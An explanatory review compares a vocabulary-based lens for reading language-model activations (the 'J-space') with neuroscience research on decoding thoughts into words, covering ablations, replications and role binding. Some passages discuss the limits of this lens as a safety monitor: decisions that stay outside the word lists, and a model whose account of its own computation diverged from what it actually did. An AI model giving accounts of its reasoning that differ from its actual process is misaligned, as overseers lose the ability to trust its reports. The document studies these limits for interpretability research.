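The J-space part made up roughly 10% to 15% of the variance of the concept directions used in two experiments. The first experiment asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it. Each concept's direction was the average activation just before the model answered a "Tell me about" prompt for that concept, minus the average for 100 other concepts. The second experiment used 90 two-step questions with an unspoken intermediate, such as China. Each intermediate's direction was the average activation over prompts that hinted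 at it in different ways and asked different things about it, minus the average over all intermediates.

| What the swap exchanges | New item among the top five answers | New answer to the two-step question ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| The concept's own J-lens vector | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of its direction | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

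In the last row, the researchers held the relevant J-space values at their pre-swap levels. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder affects two-step answers mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. In the naming experiment, the researchers scaled all changes to the same size, although the J-space part is naturally much shorter than the remainder. The 59% and 5% therefore measure how strongly the model responds to changes of equal size, not how much each part contributes in an unaltered activation. Holding the J-space fixed also leaves the original concept in place, which keeps pushing the model towards the original answer, so this test may hide some direct influence from the remainder. Even so, a part with only about a tenth of the variance produced an effect as large as 61%, so a part's share of the variance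 can't be treated as its share of the reasoning.

The model's weights help explain the imbalance. In the workspace layers, the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but it does not preferentially amplify the directions that individual neurons write to. About 1% of attention heads in these layers seem to specialise in copying J-space content between tokens. Disabling them cut how often the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, but changed its top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for random heads.

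The size of the effect varies by concept. Gurnee and colleagues applied one swap to several questions about the same thing, such as a country's capital, language and continent. The swap produced the expected answer in 42 of 48 trials with countries, and in none of the 48 with number words. They suggest that the model either calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in directions that do not match the number tokens.

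### What survives without the J-space

To test a wider range of abilities, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active J-lens directions at every token. They left in place the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the model would not fail only because it could no longer output the answer. They ran light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation, which covered different ranges of layers. The table groups the fourteen tasks they tried.

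| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA) |
| Falls well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, analogies, summaries, trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-step questions, translation, writing sonnets |
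| Depends on whether the model writes out its steps | School maths problems (GSM8K) with written steps, which hold up much better, and the same problems without them |

On two-step questions, heavy ablation reduced accuracy from near-perfect to almost zero. It affected predictions on ordinary text much less, and those that changed usually depended on something the model had to infer from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model stayed fluent but gave a more generic continuation.

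The paper says the surviving tasks need only shallow classification, comparison or factual recall. Recall does not quite fit, because the model kept its score on exam questions but lost much of it on trivia. All five surviving tasks let the model choose between options or copy from the text, while the seven that failed require it to produce something new. The format may therefore matter as much as the amount of reasoning. Ten vectors are also fewer than the 25 or so usually active, so a surviving task may still partly use the J-space.

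### Reasoning without written steps

The maths results suggest that a model needs the J-space less when it can write down its intermediate steps. Some researchers, however, are training models to reason without producing text. These latent reasoning models feed a final-layer activation back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested whether a vocabulary-based decoder could recover the missing steps. They applied two training methods, Coconut and CODI, to GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, and allowed six wordless steps per problem. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all six steps, so there was little point in decoding them. The steps did affect the answers on arithmetic word problems.

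For each step, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the ten tokens that the unembedding matrix ranked highest. They then searched these lists for a known correct solution, working backwards from the answer and requiring each equation's inputs to appear before its result. In one problem, the model must find the total time someone spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The lists contain 3 and 10, then 30, then 5 and 8, then 40, then 70. At best, the search found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly.

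The researchers knew which equations to look for, and with ten candidates per step, some matches could have occurred by chance. The lists contained the right numbers in a sensible order, but this did not establish that the model had multiplied 10 by 3. A second method, which did not need known solutions, generated possible steps and tested each one by altering the prompt and checking whether the lists changed as predicted. It found a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

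The conditions favoured the decoder because the wordless steps are final-layer activations, which the unembedding matrix normally reads, and both methods teach the models to reason from written solutions. Even so, the CODI version of Llama spread its probability so widely that it took the top 5,000 tokens to cover what the top ten covered in the other three models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, warns in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) that extensive training in latent reasoning might move the activations further from human language.

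### Results on open models

Nanda and two colleagues ran the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, and the results were more mixed than the overall verdict. According to Nanda's review, swaps changed what the model said it was thinking of, but only weakly. The translation and typing-error tests worked, while the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of experimental mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs like France and Paris were too closely related. Even so, the replication does not confirm one of the main pieces of evidence that the J-space carries intermediate steps.

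Other results lend some support. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* describes two models that reuse the same weights repeatedly. In both, J-lens content could be put into words and used to steer the output. *Pranav Viswanath's Shortform*, a short forum post, reports splitting concepts such as "secrecy" into two parts and injecting each into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model reported the J-space part and denied noticing the other, which still influenced its behaviour. The lens performed poorly on GPT-2 small, however. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that refitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made essentially no difference, so a shortage of data is probably not the reason.

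Davide and Collovà (*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, 2026) studied cases in which the Italian model Minerva-7B repeated a falsehood from the prompt although the correct answer was in its J-lens list. Deleting the J-lens direction for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of 25 cases, while deleting a random direction never did. They also trained a probe for truth that was 77% accurate, but deleting its direction restored no answers, so the model may not use the information the probe detects. But the comparison is uneven, because the probe came from an earlier layer and because deleting the direction for a false word makes the model less likely to produce that word.

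*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the idea that decisions happen in the J-space. Kawada and Kellis gave models a problem together with a proposed answer from a source such as a calculator, and tested separately whether the model could judge the answer and whether it would use it. On problems with logical constraints, models used 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. In a Llama model, the state that determined whether the model used the answer was entirely in the remainder, outside the J-space. A Qwen model showed the same separation. Someone reading a word list could therefore see that the model judges an answer to be wrong, but not that it is about to use it.

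*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) found that in three open models, a probe could identify who did what to whom from the full activation, but it did worse with the J-space than with a random subspace of the same size.

### When the instrument defines the space

All these measurements rely on the J-lens to decide what counts as J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results follow from that choice. The lens picks out directions by their average effect on the words a model produces, so we would expect those directions to have some influence on what the model reports.

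The definition does not guarantee all of their results. In one experiment, they described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked the model to name either the country described or a country *not* described. The lens had selected a "France" direction because it promotes that word. Deleting this direction in the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country, so the direction had been helping the model avoid the word.

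The size of the remainder also depends partly on the method. The remainder contains everything that 25 single-token vectors fail to reproduce, including concepts like photosynthesis that have a name but no token of their own. When Gurnee and colleagues described activations of Haiku 4.5 with ten short phrases instead, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average. They had rescaled the activations first, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 10%, but it suggests that longer expressions can capture some of what single tokens leave out.

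It is similarly unclear why the J-lens lists are mostly noise before layer 38. The early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may be unable to read it. An example from *MicroLens* (2026) supports the second explanation, at least for the small model Gemma 3 4B. The prompt asks the model for the opposite of a word. Changing the word's activation stops affecting the answer after layer 21 or 22, because information about the word has already passed to later tokens. The J-lens detected "undue" early enough, and swapping it for "rural" in layers 18 to 20 changed the answer from "due" to "urban". But swapping "comfortable" for "unfold" never produced "fold", because the J-lens did not rank "comfortable" in its top five until layer 23, after the model had finished using the word.

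Gurnee and colleagues tested the boundary at layer 38 without the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and added a blend of two countries' input vectors in place of a name. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. Something in the model seems to change at that depth, but the part of the activation outside the J-space made the same jump, somewhat later and less sharply, so the change is not confined to the part that words can describe.

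The explanation for this selectivity also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues propose that models use the J-space for flexible tasks and bypass it for automatic ones, but they also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independent of the J-space. Under that definition, no experiment could contradict the proposal, and accepting a calculator's wrong answer would count as automatic. They say they cannot yet predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space. Without such predictions, a safety researcher who finds nothing suspicious in a word list cannot tell whether the relevant decision would have appeared there.

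## What has neuroscience learned from decoding thought into words?

Neuroscientists who decode brain activity into words face the same uncertainty. A decoder may produce the right words from information that the brain doesn't use, and when it produces nothing, the information may still be there in a form it can't read. Neuroscientists have worked on both problems for about two decades.

### From brain scan to text

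Most of this research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often about 2 mm wide, and gives a number for each. A semantic decoder relates these numbers to the meaning of a text, represented as a vector. Researchers usually derive this vector from the contexts in which words occur, so words with similar uses have similar vectors.

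To build a decoder, researchers record a person's brain activity for many words, stories or videos, then fit a linear map between the recordings and the corresponding vectors. Some decoders use the map to predict a vector from a new recording and search for text with a similar vector. Others use an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from text. They run it on many candidate sentences and keep the one whose predicted brain activity is closest to the real recording.

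An encoding model can predict brain activity for sentences that nobody has tested in a scanner. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025), researchers wrote five sentences each about people, places and food, such as "A plate of spaghetti", and predicted the activity that matching pictures would evoke. The predictions reproduced known differences in how the brain responds to the three categories.

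Unlike the J-lens, which comes from the model's own derivatives, all these maps need examples with known meanings. In that respect they resemble probes.

### Nouns and sentences

An early encoding model came from Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*. They described each noun with 25 numbers, one for each of 25 verbs such as "eat", "push" and "ride". Each number measured how often the noun occurs near that verb in a trillion-word collection of text. For "celery", the value for "eat" was 0.84. The model predicts the activity $y_v$ of voxel $v$ for a noun $w$ as a weighted sum:

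$$y_v = \sum_{i=1}^{25} c_{vi}\, f_i(w)$$

Here $f_i(w)$ is the noun's value for the $i$-th verb, and $c_{vi}$ is a weight that the researchers fitted separately for each person.

Nine people viewed 60 nouns with matching pictures. The researchers fitted the weights to 58 of the nouns, predicted the scans for the other two, and checked whether each prediction was closer to the right scan. The predictions were closer to the right scans in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The model had learned something general about meaning, since accuracy was still 70% when the training set contained no nouns from the categories of the two test nouns. It was worse at distinguishing similar nouns, with only 62% accuracy when both test nouns came from the same category, such as celery and corn.

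In *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018) worked in the other direction, from scan to vector. They wanted a decoder for any topic, but nobody can spend long enough in a scanner to read a whole vocabulary. So they sorted about 30,000 words into 200 clusters of similar meaning, dropped 20 that were hard to interpret, and picked one word from each of the remaining 180. Sixteen people saw these words in sentences, with pictures and among related words.

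The researchers then used the decoder, trained only on single concepts, on scans of people reading whole sentences. The table shows how often it could tell two sentences apart in an experiment with eight people and 384 sentences. Guessing would give 50%.

| The two sentences come from | Whole brain | Language network only | Visual network only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different topics (an accordion and a butterfly) | 81% | 75% | 65% |
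| Different passages on one topic (an accordion and a clarinet) | 70% | 67% | 58% |
| The same passage (both about an accordion) | 68% | 64% | 55% |

In the test most like a vocabulary-based decoder, Pereira and colleagues ranked all 30,000 words by similarity to the decoded vector. The highest-ranked word from a typical sentence came about 1,200th, compared with about 4,200th by chance. At least one of the sentence's words reached the top 300 for 24% of sentences in this experiment and 33% in another. A list of the top ten words would therefore have contained none of the words in most sentences, though it might have included synonyms or related words.

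Even with better scans, the decoder could not have distinguished sentences that differed only in word order, because the researchers represented each sentence by the average of the vectors for its content words. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" therefore had the same vector. The researchers also tried vectors computed from whole sentences, with virtually the same results. But they hadn't designed the test sentences to differ only in word order, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether the brain activity contained word-order information.

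### Stories, imagined speech and silent films

By 2023, researchers could decode continuous text from brain activity. Tang, LeBel, Jain and Huth at the University of Texas at Austin built a decoder that does this, described in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), an article from the US National Institutes of Health, which helped fund the work. They recorded three people's brain activity while they listened to 16 hours of spoken stories, and trained a separate decoder for each person.

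On new stories, the decoder sometimes reproduced the exact words but more often gave the gist. When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". It got the topic right but changed "I" to "she" and replaced not having a license with not having started to learn.

The researchers could also tell from the decoder's output which of five short stories a participant was silently imagining. The decoder gave general descriptions of events in silent films, so it did not depend on the sound of speech, though participants may have described the films to themselves as they watched. Participants could stop it from reproducing a story they were hearing by silently naming animals or telling themselves another story.

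*Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger dataset of electrical and magnetic recordings from 723 people who read or heard five million words in total. The decoder could identify words missing from its training data, and its accuracy kept rising with the amount of data.

### Mind captioning

All these decoders were trained on people reading or listening, though pictures accompanied some of the words. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) trained a decoder on people watching silent videos. Six native Japanese speakers watched about 2,200 short clips, and other people wrote 20 English captions for each clip. Horikawa used a language model to turn the captions into vectors, then fit a linear regression to predict these vectors from the viewers' brain scans.

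Horikawa turned each predicted vector into text with a search that starts from a meaningless placeholder. A second language model suggests words to insert or replace, and the search keeps the versions whose vectors best match the one decoded from the brain. After 100 rounds, the result is usually a sentence. The generated text was enough to pick out the right video from 100 candidates about half the time. When participants recalled a video with their eyes closed, accuracy was nearly 40% for the best of them. Reading the written cues that told them which video to recall is unlikely to explain this result on its own, because accuracy was lower while they were reading the cues, and close to chance for most of them.

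Horikawa then tested whether the word order reflected anything in the brain. Descriptions with shuffled words still identified the videos fairly well, so an unordered list of the words would have been useful. But shuffling made it harder to tell the right video from the wrong ones, even when only the nouns changed places. The original descriptions also matched the decoded vectors better than nearly all shuffled versions, but this is weaker evidence because the search had selected the originals for that match.

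Horikawa also tested whether the language model in the search had added the structure, by training the decoder on captions with shuffled words and running the same search. The output contained many of the right words in an incoherent order, so the language model does not automatically turn a set of concepts into a sensible sentence.

The clips came from the web and mostly showed events happening in the usual way. A decoder that detects a man, a dog and biting can therefore guess that the dog bit the man and nearly always be right. Horikawa says the study did not test scenes such as "a man bites a dog", and that it is unclear which relations the method really captures.

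Leaving out the brain's language network made little difference. Horikawa located this network in each participant by comparing responses to real sentences and to nonsense. Without its voxels, the decoder still chose the right video from 100 almost half the time, and shuffling the words still lowered accuracy. Decoding from the language network alone was not highly accurate. Other areas, from the visual cortex into the parietal and frontal lobes, contained enough information for a structured description.

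### Words that come from the decoder

A fluent decoded sentence can contain more information than the brain recording it came from. The extra information comes from the decoder's prior, which is what it has learned about which texts are likely. Horikawa avoided the captioning networks used in some earlier studies, because they can produce a well-formed sentence from features that only identify objects. Such a network might output "a dog chasing a ball" from features that identify only a dog and a ball.

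*Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) divides the work this way by design. Electrical recordings from the scalp are too noisy to specify a whole sentence, so the method recovers a few key content words and then builds a sentence around them. This could help someone who can't speak, but a researcher studying what the brain represents has to separate the recovered words from the added ones.

The reader of a word list decoded from a language model adds the relations between the words, but can at least see which words came from the decoder.

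The training examples also limit the output. Horikawa asked the caption writers to describe what was visible, not how it made them feel, and the decoded descriptions rarely mention emotions. This is not evidence that the participants felt no emotion.

### Information the brain may not use

Neuroscientists often treat successful decoding as strong evidence of what a brain area represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. They accept that the information must be present in the recording, but object that a classifier can use any difference between two conditions, and the rest of the brain may not respond to that difference.

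Their best example is visual motion, which a brain area called MT+ specialises in processing. Most cells in MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet a study they cite decoded motion from fMRI with 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in MT+. A bias in how V1 responds to different directions appears to explain the difference. Someone who relied on decoding accuracy alone would have picked the wrong area as the brain's main motion processor.

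Restricting the analysis to linear classifiers does not solve the problem. Researchers prefer them because a single neuron could in principle compute the same weighted sum, so the information seems to be in a usable form. But Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because they will find some combination of hundreds of voxels that separates two conditions, whether or not any neuron computes it.

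Comparing decoding with behaviour gives some evidence of whether the brain uses the decoded information. In one experiment, people had to tell shapes apart, and a classifier could decode the shape category from two visual regions. In the lateral occipital cortex, decoding worked only on trials where the person answered correctly, which suggests that the answer depended on this region. In the other region, decoding did not depend on whether the answer was correct. But even a correlation with behaviour can mislead, because a region may contain information that only correlates with what the brain uses.

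Ritchie and colleagues prefer a psychological model that predicts behaviour from the structure of the activity. For example, people should classify an object faster when its activity pattern lies further from the boundary between two categories, and experiments have found that they do.

These objections apply most directly to probes, which researchers train on labels in the same way. They probably apply to Davide and Collovà's truth probe, since deleting its direction restored no correct answers. A vocabulary-based decoder is less prone to this error because researchers don't train it on the property in question. But a word can still appear in its list without affecting the task, as "Spanish" apparently did when the model continued a Spanish passage.

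### When a decoder finds nothing

The opposite mistake is to conclude that information is absent because a decoder fails to find it. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compared fMRI with recordings from single neurons to find out what fMRI misses. The recordings came from the macaque face patches, a set of small brain areas that process faces.

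From fMRI activity in every face patch, researchers could decode which way a face was pointing, but not whose face it was. Yet single neurons in the patches towards the front of the brain represented identity very strongly. In one patch, AL, the neurons encoded both properties, but only the viewpoint could be decoded from the scans.

Dubois and colleagues attribute this to how the neurons are arranged. Suppose that two voxels contain 100 neurons each. A face pointing left activates 80 neurons in the first voxel and 20 in the second, and a face pointing right does the reverse. Each voxel's total changes with the viewpoint, so fMRI can distinguish the two viewpoints. Now suppose that Anna's face activates 50 neurons in each voxel and Maria's face activates the other 50 in each. Every neuron responds to only one of the two women, but each voxel's total is the same for both faces. Neurons that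 prefer the same viewpoint tend to cluster, as in the first case, while neurons that prefer the same identity cluster only weakly.

Even a better classifier could not recover identity from those totals, because the measurement has already removed it. The closest equivalent in the J-lens is its averaging across contexts, where effects of opposite sign cancel. But the model's full activations are still available, so a researcher can analyze them with another method.

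The monkey study could show that fMRI had missed something only because the researchers also had electrodes in the same areas. For language models, the second source of evidence often has to be the model's behaviour. For example, while the model was simply continuing a text, the count of characters in a line did not appear near the top of the J-lens list, but researchers knew to look for it because the model broke its lines in the right place.

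### Thinking without language

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that people do not think mainly in words. If they are right, even a good word decoder might miss much of a thought. They review evidence that either language or thought can fail while the other remains largely intact (a double dissociation). Brain imaging also supports their view. Fedorenko told MIT News that when researchers measure the brain's language mechanisms directly, they find that thinking hardly engages them. Horikawa cites related work on people with global aphasia, a severe loss of the ability to speak and understand language, who can still make sense of complex visual events.

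Watumull disagrees in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a 2024 reply, maintaining that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. The argument draws on linguistic theory and the philosophy of art and includes no competing brain measurements. Some thought does take the form of words. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) reports on four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, where silently spoken words produced recognisable activity. The set had only seven words, but such a decoder is meant to detect words that the person is actually thinking.

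A thought that does not consist of words may still be describable in words. The mind-captioning decoder produced intelligible English from native Japanese speakers without using the language network, but it needed a way to describe a whole scene. Similarly, a description might express a state in a language model that is not word-like, although a list of ten separate tokens may be a poor description. Neuroscientists have had more specific difficulties with the roles that people and objects play in an event, with rules and motor skills, and with mental maps and memories that leave no sustained activity.

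### What people say and what they do

Verbal reports are also incomplete because people often cannot say why they did something. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), leading proponents of global workspace theory, discuss this in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the J-space. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run unconsciously and in parallel. A person becomes conscious of a piece of information when the brain broadcasts it to all of them, including those that produce speech, which is why people can report what they are conscious of.

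They give two examples of reports that diverge from action. In choice blindness, people choose one of two options and the experimenter secretly gives them the other. Many don't notice, and they explain a choice they never made. In certain visual illusions, a person misjudges the size of an object but still reaches for it with the right grip. They write that people can introspect accurately on little except slow, step-by-step thinking, and often invent explanations for the rest.

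Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space has a similar gap, though they say the evidence is not yet sufficient. They cite earlier work by Anthropic, which found that a Claude model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with its internal computation. The models that Kawada and Kellis tested may be another case, because they used wrong answers that they could correctly reject when asked. In the illusion, by contrast, the hand is more accurate than the report.

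The commentary also proposes tests that psychologists already use on people and animals, such as trace conditioning, in which a subject learns that one event predicts another after a gap. People can learn the connection unconsciously when there is no gap, but they seem to need awareness when the gap lasts a second or two. Following this suggestion, Anthropic researchers gave Claude sequences in which the first word determined the last, for example "violin" and "river", and varied the number of words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the model's completions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. If this holds up, word lists may be better at revealing information that a model has to keep available than associations it can apply immediately.

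Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space a landmark for consciousness research. They wrote their commentary in exchanges with the Anthropic team, which ran some of the experiments at their suggestion, so it is informed but not an independent replication. They also think that counting output tokens may have inflated the estimate of 25 active concepts, which is far above the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory.

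### Where the comparison breaks down

Activity is far easier to measure in a language model than in a brain. Horikawa had one scan per second, shifted the data by four seconds because blood flow responds slowly, and averaged five repetitions of each test video to reduce noise. In a model, researchers can record every activation exactly and run the same prompt as often as they like. They can also compute how each number in an activation affects the output, which no one can do for a whole brain, and they use this to build the J-lens. Missing data therefore doesn't explain why a lens fails to show a state that a model is using.

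Researchers can also change a language model's activations at will. Dehaene and Naccache describe the swap experiments as something that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Because brain researchers can seldom do such experiments in people, much of the dispute over whether the brain uses decodable information remains. Ablations and swaps can directly test whether a language model uses such information.

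Loops between brain areas keep a conscious thought active over time, whereas a transformer has no such loops within a pass and relies on attention to earlier positions. A concept missing from the decoder's list at the current token may therefore still be available at an earlier one, so a researcher has to check the whole text.

For word lists, the most important difference between brains and language models is their output. A brain controls a body, and Mitchell and colleagues' model reflected this. The pattern it learned for "eat" included a region that is probably part of the taste cortex. A text-only language model produces only tokens, even when it writes code or operates software, and its pretraining rewards only predicting them. This may favour internal codes that are easy to turn into words, in which case word lists would reveal more of a model's thinking than of a person's.

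Dehaene and Naccache note that J-space activity is "spiky", with a few strong values among many weak ones, as they would expect from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. But the J-lens assigns one direction to each token, so some of this resemblance to words may come from the lens. Training on tokens also doesn't require every intermediate step to have a name, since a model can use an unnamed code for line length and still produce the right text.

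## Can a word list show who did what to whom?

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" describe different events with the same words, so a readout of "dog", "bit" and "man" fits both. A reader can guess which event is more likely, but sometimes both are plausible. Suppose a company, the operator, runs a customer service assistant built on a language model, and the J-lens lists "user", "operator" and "deceive". The list fits a user deceiving the operator, in which case the model may be the target of a fraud, but it also fits an operator deceiving the user, in which case the model may be taking part in one.

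The list lacks binding, the link between each concept and its role or properties. The main roles in these sentences are the agent, who acts, and the patient, who is acted on. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that a model combines its concepts into relations, assigns them roles or organises them under "some richer grammar". They therefore regard the J-space as a useful but incomplete first approximation.

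### Why a sum loses the roles and a product keeps them

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same verb, so we can leave it out. If the vector for "dog" is (1, 0) and the vector for "man" is (0, 1), adding them gives (1, 1) for both sentences.

Adding a label for each role doesn't help. Suppose "agent" is (1, 0) and "patient" is (0, 1), and each noun's numbers are followed by those of its role. In the first sentence, the dog is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the man is (0, 1, 0, 1). In the second, the dog is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the man is (0, 1, 1, 0). Both pairs add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), which shows that there is a dog, a man, an agent and a patient, but not which noun has which role.

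In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying each concept by its role before adding. If $f_i$ is a concept (the filler) and $r_i$ is its role, the code for the sentence is

$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

where $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. The four results stand for dog-as-agent, dog-as-patient, man-as-agent and man-as-patient.

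| What goes into the sum | "The dog bit the man" | "The man bit the dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Concepts followed by role labels | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Products of concepts and roles | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

The first and third numbers in the last row identify the agent. For the first sentence they are (1, 0), meaning the dog, and for the second they are (0, 1), meaning the man.

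An activation can contain these products and still produce a word list that doesn't show who did what to whom. The decoder has one direction for "dog" and one for "man". If each direction responds equally to its noun as agent and as patient, both words score 1 for both sentences. The J-lens averages over texts in which a noun plays many roles, so its direction for that noun is probably close to neutral between them. The activation may well have a separate direction for dog-as-agent, but the vocabulary has no token for it.

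Language models seem to use something like role-filler products. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes probes that read the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a single activation, and shows that researchers can build such probes from role-filler products instead of training them. For large language models, the activation came from the last layer at the full stop. A logit lens applied there would list candidates for the next word.

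*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports that activations form distinct clusters for different roles, which separate further in deeper layers. Some neurons respond selectively to one role, such as agent or location, and ablations confirmed that these neurons matter.

### What brain researchers had to build in

A brain decoder that represents each sentence as the average of its words, as Pereira and colleagues' did, has the problem shown in the first row of the table. Neuroscientists who wanted to find roles had to include them in the analysis.

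In 2015 Frankland and Greene scanned 25 people reading sentences such as "the dog chased the cat", built from four nouns and five verbs in every combination. They used classifiers to identify from each scan who did the action and to whom. Each sentence appeared at random in the active or passive voice, so the order of the nouns did not reveal the answer. In the left mid-superior temporal cortex, they found neighbouring subregions that carried the identity of the agent and of the patient. The patterns also generalised to verbs that were not in the classifier's training data. According to Medical Xpress (2015), they compared the arrangement to a set of slots, with the brain routing each piece of information to the right one.

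*Two Ways to Build a Thought* (Frankland and Greene, 2020) describes a later experiment in which 48 people read 240 sentences about unfamiliar events, such as a cow approaching a crow. The encoding models predicted brain activity from features of each sentence. Some features were nouns alone, while others combined a noun with a broad role (moose-as-agent) or with a role specific to one verb (moose-as-surpriser). Each combined feature is a product, since it equals 1 only when the noun fills that role.

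The left mid-superior temporal cortex reused the broad combinations across verbs, while the anterior-medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, reused the verb-specific ones. Part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, instead responded with dissimilar patterns to events that shared such a combination. The brain therefore seems to have more than one code for who did what to whom, and a decoder built for one could miss the others.

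In *Predicting the brain activation pattern associated with the propositional content of a sentence*, Wang, Cherkassky and Just (2017) described each word with 42 features of meaning, such as "person" or "change of location", and six variables for its role. Seven people read 240 sentences, including "The flood damaged the hospital". The model predicted the brain activity for each sentence, and the researchers ranked all 240 predictions by similarity to the real scan. The rank accuracy was 0.82 with the role variables and 0.80 without them, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

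The difference is small partly because most of the sentences allow only one sensible assignment of roles. A dime can't find a child, for example. Another reason is that the model predicts a sentence's activity by averaging the predictions for its words. If the fitted map is linear, as the paper's description of its weights suggests, the role variables work like the labels in the second row of the table, and swapping the agent and the patient would leave the prediction unchanged.

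Wang and colleagues therefore learned more about roles from a smaller study of reversible sentences, such as "The rabbit punches the monkey". They decoded the two animals' roles directly, with an average accuracy of 80% across five people. Some of the informative voxels were in regions that the main study had not identified. An earlier study from the same group, *Identifying thematic roles from neural representations measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Wang, Cherkassky and colleagues, 2016), had shown that the brain represents an object such as a rabbit differently when it is the agent than when it is the patient.

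Some evidence suggests that the brain uses this information. Wang and colleagues cite Frankland and Greene's finding that activity in the superior temporal cortex mediates responses in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion.

Researchers can also leave the roles unspecified and use vectors computed from whole sentences. Neuroscience News' *More Than Words* describes an encoding model based on InferSent, a network that turns sentences into vectors. In many brain regions, the model predicted parts of the fMRI signal that models based on unordered words, or on word vectors combined by grammatical rules, could not. This suggests that the brain represents sentence-level meaning, but the improvement may come from aspects of meaning other than roles. Mind captioning also compares whole sentences with the decoded activity. None of these methods recovers relations from a finished list of words.

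### Tags and slots in language models

Role labels cancel out when they are added into one sum. A language model can avoid much of this problem because it has a separate activation for each token, so each concept can keep its own label at its own position.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that models use such labels, called binding IDs. Given the text "The square is red. The circle is blue.", the model attaches one abstract label to both "square" and "red" and a different one to "circle" and "blue". To answer a question about the circle's colour, it retrieves the colour with the circle's label. When the researchers swapped the positions of the two attributes' activations, the model still paired each attribute with its original entity, so it was matching labels rather than positions. This mechanism does not require a label to resemble a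 word.

In 2024 Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built propositional probes, which aim to extract whole statements from activations instead of separate concepts. As Dawlah and colleagues explain, these probes first identify a subspace of the residual stream that carries the relevant information. A vocabulary-based decoder has no equivalent step.

Models use more than tags to track which entities belong together. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. They found that retrieval by an entity's place in the sequence works well near the beginning and end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. Models supplement it with a lexical mechanism, which uses the word bound to the answer, and a reflexive mechanism, which points directly to the answer.

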